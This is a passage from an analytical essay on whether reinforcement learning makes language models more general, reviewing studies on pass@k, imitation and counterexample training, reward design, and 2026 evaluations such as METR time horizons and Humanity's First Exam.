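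The argument covers only what a model learns directly from the problems it fails. Practice on easier problems could still teach it something that helps it solve the harder ones, and it would then start to get rewards for those too.

Cai and colleagues used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that each model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They had a stronger model write solutions to 20 of these problems and trained the weaker model to imitate those solutions. Then they used reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary training with a verifier lowered it by 0.5.

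Across the five models, there were 538 cases in which the original model failed a test problem 256 times. After the special training, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of failures fell only to 350, because the models also failed 38 problems they could previously solve.

These gains may overstate what the models learned. Before training, Cai and colleagues' Qwen3-8B solved only 23% of AIME 2024 and 12% of AIME 2025 in 256 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pre-trained version of Qwen3-8B solved 68% of AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 with the same number of attempts. Differences in the prompt, the version of the model or the permitted length of answers might explain the gap. If Cai and colleagues' setup limited the original model's performance, that model may already have been able to produce some of the "new" solutions.

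Cai and colleagues' results for ordinary training also vary more than the average suggests. Without a teacher's help, ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, including from 12% to 37% on AIME 2025, but it lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on MATH500 from 74% to 55%. They also cite work in which longer and more carefully controlled reinforcement learning let models solve problems they couldn't solve before. So the limit Yue and colleagues found doesn't seem to apply to every model and training method.

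### A few hundred choices

Zhang and colleagues looked for the tokens that account for the improvement from training with a verifier. This training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, raised the original model's score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

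These solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed token choices per solution. Each choice could also change everything that came after it.

The trained model tended to begin with "Alright", and forcing the original model to do the same raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%. Text that opens this way may be more likely to continue with careful working. The trained model also often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the original model's solutions cut its score to 4.5%. Reinforcement learning had taught the trained model something about when to stop and check that the rule didn't capture.

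With 256 attempts, the original and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The mixture of the two solved 67.5%, which was clearly better than the trained model, but its lead over the original could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish that reinforcement learning created reasoning the original model couldn't produce.

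The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an old one may matter less for generality than this dispute implies. Suppose a job has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would finish the job about once in 5 billion attempts. If training raised that rate to 99%, the model would finish more than a third of the time. It would have learned no new kind of step, but in practice it could do a job it couldn't do before. Rewarding only finished jobs wouldn't produce this improvement, because the model would almost never finish one, so it would have to practise on shorter jobs first.

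The value of a rare success also depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A model that finds one correct proof in 256 attempts is useful if a proof checker can pick it out, but a patient who asks for a diagnosis 256 times has no such checker to identify the correct answer.

### Imitation and reinforcement

Yue and colleagues found one kind of training that did extend what a model could solve. When developers trained a small model to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, its pass@$k$ was well above the original model's, even when both were allowed many attempts. DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave the small model information that a mark of right or wrong couldn't provide.

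But imitation can hurt performance. In Yin and colleagues' study, training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 5,000 worked math solutions raised its AIME score from 7.7% to 14.8%, slightly more than training with a verifier did, but lowered its MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, found a more striking failure. They removed one condition from each of a set of undergraduate mathematics theorems and kept the 4,707 resulting statements for which they had a working program to check counterexamples. For example, every continuous function on a closed interval is bounded, but this is false without "closed", and $1/x$ between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. A human expert agreed with the programs' results on 173 of 177 counterexamples.

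The team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 1,000 correct counterexamples, then continued with reinforcement learning on about 3,500 more false statements. They also tested it on 347 true theorems, although its training included no true theorems. The table gives averages over four training runs, using the same style of prompt as in training.

| Model | Finds a valid counterexample | Recognises a true theorem |
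|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 27% |
| After imitation | 35% (one run) | 0% |
| Then reinforcement, with partial credit | 49% | 33% |
| Then reinforcement, without partial credit | 46% | 66% |

After imitation training, the model tried to refute true theorems. Given a theorem about when the limit of continuous functions is continuous, it offered the textbook sequence $x^n$ as a counterexample, though $x^n$ doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. As with the cows and camels, its training was consistent with two rules, here "always give a counterexample" and "give one if the statement is false".

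The decline from the original model's 27% is a little less simple than it looks, because that model ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the original model was right 36% of the time, and the imitating model wrongly called 70% of the theorems false.

Reinforcement learning repaired the damage, but it started from the model already trained by imitation, used more data, and took about nine hours, compared with under five minutes for imitation. We therefore can't tell how reinforcement learning would have done alone, or whether more imitation training on better examples would have worked as well.

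The comparison between the two rewards is better controlled, because both versions started from the same model and trained on the same statements. The two rewards differed in how they scored an unsuccessful answer.

| Response to a false statement | Reward with partial credit | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| A valid counterexample | 1.00 | 1 |
| An example that meets the conditions but doesn't refute the statement | 0.35 | 0 |
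| "None" | −0.20 | 0 |

With partial credit, a wrong example earned more reward than answering "none", so training favoured always offering an example. Without partial credit, the two earned the same reward, and the model answered "none" more often. That answer was wrong for the false statements it practised on but right for true theorems. This small change in the reward therefore made a 33-point difference on a task that neither version had practised, while their success at finding counterexamples stayed about the same. The advantage of training without partial credit was much less consistent when the researchers asked the model directly whether a theorem was true, averaging 4 points and reversing in one of the four runs.

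Some of what the model learned transferred to ordinary mathematics. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the model scored 83% before this training, 82% after imitation, and 88% after reinforcement with either reward. Scores on MATH500 rose far more, from 13% to 65%, but the original model had scored poorly largely because it didn't give its answers in the required form.

Zouak and colleagues conclude that finding counterexamples is a basic mathematical skill that ordinary training neglects. Their training did transfer to other tasks, but this doesn't show that the gain depended on counterexamples. Yin and colleagues' model improved at mathematics after training on chat requests, so many kinds of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

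### How much depends on the signal?

Yin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the learning signal from that of training scope. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on mathematics with a verifier scored 29.9%. Using questions from many subjects instead added 5.2 points, and using the reward model instead added 4.4. Making both changes gave 47.8%, compared with the 39.5% expected if the two effects simply added up. Each change helped much more when combined with the other, because the reward model could reward the extra variety in the prompts.

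For conversation, the signal set a limit that more data of the same kind didn't overcome. General-Reasoner-4B, another model with the same starting point, had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects. It scored 30.3%, no better than the small model trained on mathematics.

The right signal doesn't remove the effect of scope either. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for solving mathematics problems using a program that runs code. They compared it with a similar model that had the tool but no such training. The trained model averaged about 46 points higher on four mathematics tests and about 15 points higher on three broader tests that included science. Its skill with the tool carried over to the broader tests, but it gained about three times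 as much in mathematics, which it had practised. Part of that difference may come from the untrained model's very low mathematics scores, which left more room to improve.

The choice of signal can also narrow the training scope. A verifier needs a known answer or an automatic test, so developers can't use one to train a model on most conversations, or on advice whose results nobody measures. A reward model can score many more tasks, but it rewards whatever its judges like. Some of the apparent limits of verifiers in these experiments may therefore come from the narrow range of tasks they can score.

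Silver and colleagues' claim that the choice of reward matters little fits the results for mathematics and programming much better than those for conversation or true theorems. But all these experiments started from a model already trained to predict an enormous amount of text. Two rewards may lead to the same score in mathematics because both bring out what the model had learned from that text. To find out what a network can learn from a reward alone, researchers would have to start with an untrained one, as Silver's company is trying to do.

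## How general AI systems are in late 2026

Most of the models in those experiments were small, and some were old. The strongest systems of late 2026 can do much more. Researchers have tested them on freelance projects, on questions that most people find easy, on long software tasks and on open problems in mathematics.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

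If two equally good professionals did every project in this index, each would match or beat the other somewhat more than half the time, depending on how often they tied. A professional would therefore score below 100%, so Claude Fable 5.2 may be closer to a professional's level than its score of 41.3% makes it appear.

The average score doesn't show how even an agent's abilities are. An agent could score about 40% by having a 40% chance of success on every project, or by always succeeding in two fields out of five and always failing in the rest. Karpathy's argument implies something closer to the second pattern. The rise in the average since 2025 also doesn't show that agents have become better at work unlike their training, because developers may have trained them on more kinds of work.

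### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Karpathy expects language models to be oddly bad at some simple things. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for such things in *Humanity's First Exam*, writing questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least three of four people got it right and at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wrote three variants of each question, changing details such as the names or the layout. The final test has 136 of these four-question families, 79 of which use pictures.

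Eighteen models, nearly all of them released after the questions were written, answered each question six times without tools. The strictest score for a family is the probability of getting 16 correct answers when four of the six attempts at each question are picked at random:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to question $j$. A model that answers correctly all 24 times scores 1. If it makes one mistake, the fraction for that question falls to 5/15, so its score for the whole family is a third.

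The table gives percentages. The last two columns use the strict score for two of the four groups of questions.

| Model | Right on one try | Right all 16 times | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
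| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

The five best models averaged 86% on the strict score. The chances of getting each answer right multiply, like an animal's chances of surviving each of ten dangers, so small differences between models become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right.

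The strict score can make a model look more erratic than it is. A person who made random errors in 1% of answers would get 16 in a row right about 85% of the time, close to the average for the five best models. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores imply that it got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time and got the others right almost every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

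About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. Longer reasoning didn't help much with these. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This resembles the preference for likely text that McCoy and colleagues found in much older models.

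### Are people more reliable?

Nobody has given people the same test of consistency. Four people tried each original question once, and none tried the variants. They were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final test, below the single-try scores of the best models. That figure slightly overstates human accuracy, because Kelly and colleagues had removed the questions that two or more of the four got wrong. On all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time.

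The people had no calculators, and many of their mistakes were careless. For example, three out of four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. They might have done better if more had depended on the answer. Still, these results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people on easy questions in general.

The results show that people and models find different things hard. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. A model miscounting a bunch of keys looks absurd to us partly because counting keys is among the easiest tasks for us.

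The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that people who have one skill often have similar ones, whereas a model's skills are much more uneven. Kelly and colleagues found something like this in models, where failing one question only weakly predicted failing variants of it. But comparing models with people on this would require giving people the variants too.

Kelly and colleagues also chose their questions because earlier models had failed on them, so the failure rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Their results support Karpathy's description of language models as uneven, but they don't show that his explanation is right. The models' trouble with pictures might come from how they process images rather than from being able to fail without dying.

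### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures and finding the length at which it would succeed half the time. This length is called the model's 50% time horizon. One can write such a curve as

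$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

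A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can't necessarily be trusted with a 27-hour job. If $\beta$ were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about seven hours and 99% of tasks that take about 16 minutes.

Increasing task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some early progress look more impressive than it was. It doesn't explain the growth in time horizons since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

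The tasks cover a limited range, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) notes that every task is self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require people to work together. None involved a continuing exchange with a person. A model with a three-year time horizon on such tasks might therefore be unable to replace an employee for three years. The comparison with humans is also less reliable for the longest tasks, because the lengths of some of the new ones are estimates.

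### Tasks without an automatic check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR (2026) also found a gap. Its June progress report described agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. The same agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

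By November METR had added tasks that are hard to score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But models had improved at designing tests, which METR rated them "clearly below the bar" at a year earlier, and it rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

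The gap could be growing despite this progress, if models are improving faster at checkable tasks than at hard-to-check ones. Finding out would require measuring both on the same scale. METR measures performance on checkable tasks in hours and on hard-to-check tasks by its researchers' opinions, and a rise from 1 hour to 27 can't be compared with a rise from below a bar to just above it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

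OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task on which models succeed 80% of the time, using METR's measure and companies' records of their own staff's work. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that models reached 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

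The models may not account for all of this enormous difference. Naam had to estimate the METR figures from another index of ability. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees assign may be impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect worker would complete only 75% of them, and so would have no 80% time horizon. To judge how much this matters, we would need to know how often a skilled colleague completes the same requests.

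We would expect this gap if the learning signal limits generality, since a verifier can't reward a good choice of research topic. But open-ended tasks also differ from checkable ones in other ways. They often depend on unwritten knowledge, and experts may disagree about the right answer. The gap therefore doesn't show how much a better signal would improve models. Yin and colleagues' experiment suggests that a signal based on human preferences can help a great deal, at least with conversation.

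Research on AI combines both kinds of task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that AI can't yet do all of this research.

### Were the answers in the training data?

Landgrebe and Smith object to high scores on different grounds, arguing that models often do well on a benchmark because its questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which the best systems scored close to 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting scores on this benchmark, partly because models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions without looking them up.

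In an older example reported in The Yale Review, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

Some benchmark faults instead make models look worse than they are. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that uses some private code, on which leading models at first scored about 23%. They acknowledge that its tasks are longer and harder, so leaked answers don't explain the whole difference in scores. They also concede that a flawed benchmark doesn't show that an ability is missing.

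One way to avoid leaked answers is to test AI systems on unsolved problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, so an existing proof could hardly have gone unnoticed in an old paper, as the solution to an obscure problem might.

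OpenAI's results cover many areas of mathematics. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released results on 372 of them. About 63% of these were full solutions, and most of the others solved special cases. OpenAI supplied a complete, computer-checkable proof for 42% of the results. Only 78 were counterexamples, so the model could do more than search for exceptions to a rule.

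The training data did supply methods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. The technique replaces a geometric object with one from another field. He had published a paper using it, and another mathematician had extended the work. The model must have identified the technique as useful for problems he hadn't used it on. Human mathematicians make discoveries in the same way, and Sauer says they rely on a few tricks they use repeatedly.

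These results refute the idea that language models can only repeat answers from their training data. They also count against LeCun's claim that developers have to train a language model for every situation it may encounter, unless a "situation" can be as broad as "proving a theorem". *Humanity's First Exam* provides some evidence outside mathematics. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 new questions and have kept 432 private, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain scores of 96% to 98%.

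The objection may still apply to other benchmarks, and each one needs its own check. Landgrebe and Smith could also reply that success in mathematics does not refute their argument about non-ergodic processes, which concerns people and their surroundings. Correct answers are also easier to reward automatically in mathematics than in most other subjects. A model that can prove new theorems may therefore still be poor at judging which research is worth doing, as METR's results suggest.

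### Richards's test

In 2022 Richards said that larger models could persuade him that scale might be all AI needs, if developers didn't change the architecture or the way they supply the data. The models would have to behave so sensibly that "you couldn't find weird behaviors, no matter how hard you tried". At the time, he said, it didn't take much probing to find silly mistakes.

The second condition is not met. Kelly and colleagues found simple questions that even the best model gets wrong nearly every time. But such mistakes have become much harder to find. Kelly and colleagues started with 315 questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, removed more than half because they were too hard for people or had other faults, and tested newer models on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra answered almost 98% of these correctly.

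People would also fail this condition if we took it literally. Three of Kelly and colleagues' four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. We would probably call that mistake ordinary in a person but strange in a machine. To apply Richards's test fairly, we would have to decide in advance which mistakes count as strange and look for them equally hard in people and machines.

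The first condition makes the test nearly impossible to apply, because developers changed much more than the size of their models. They added long periods of reinforcement learning with automatic checks, trained models to reason at length before answering, and built artificial environments for agents to practise in. Even if the strange mistakes had disappeared completely, we couldn't have attributed that to scale alone.

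Richards expected that larger models wouldn't be enough and that developers would also have to choose the training data carefully. The history since 2022 is consistent with that but doesn't prove him right, because nobody has trained a model of today's size the way developers did in 2022. Such an experiment would show how much of the progress came from scale and how much from wider training scope and new learning signals.
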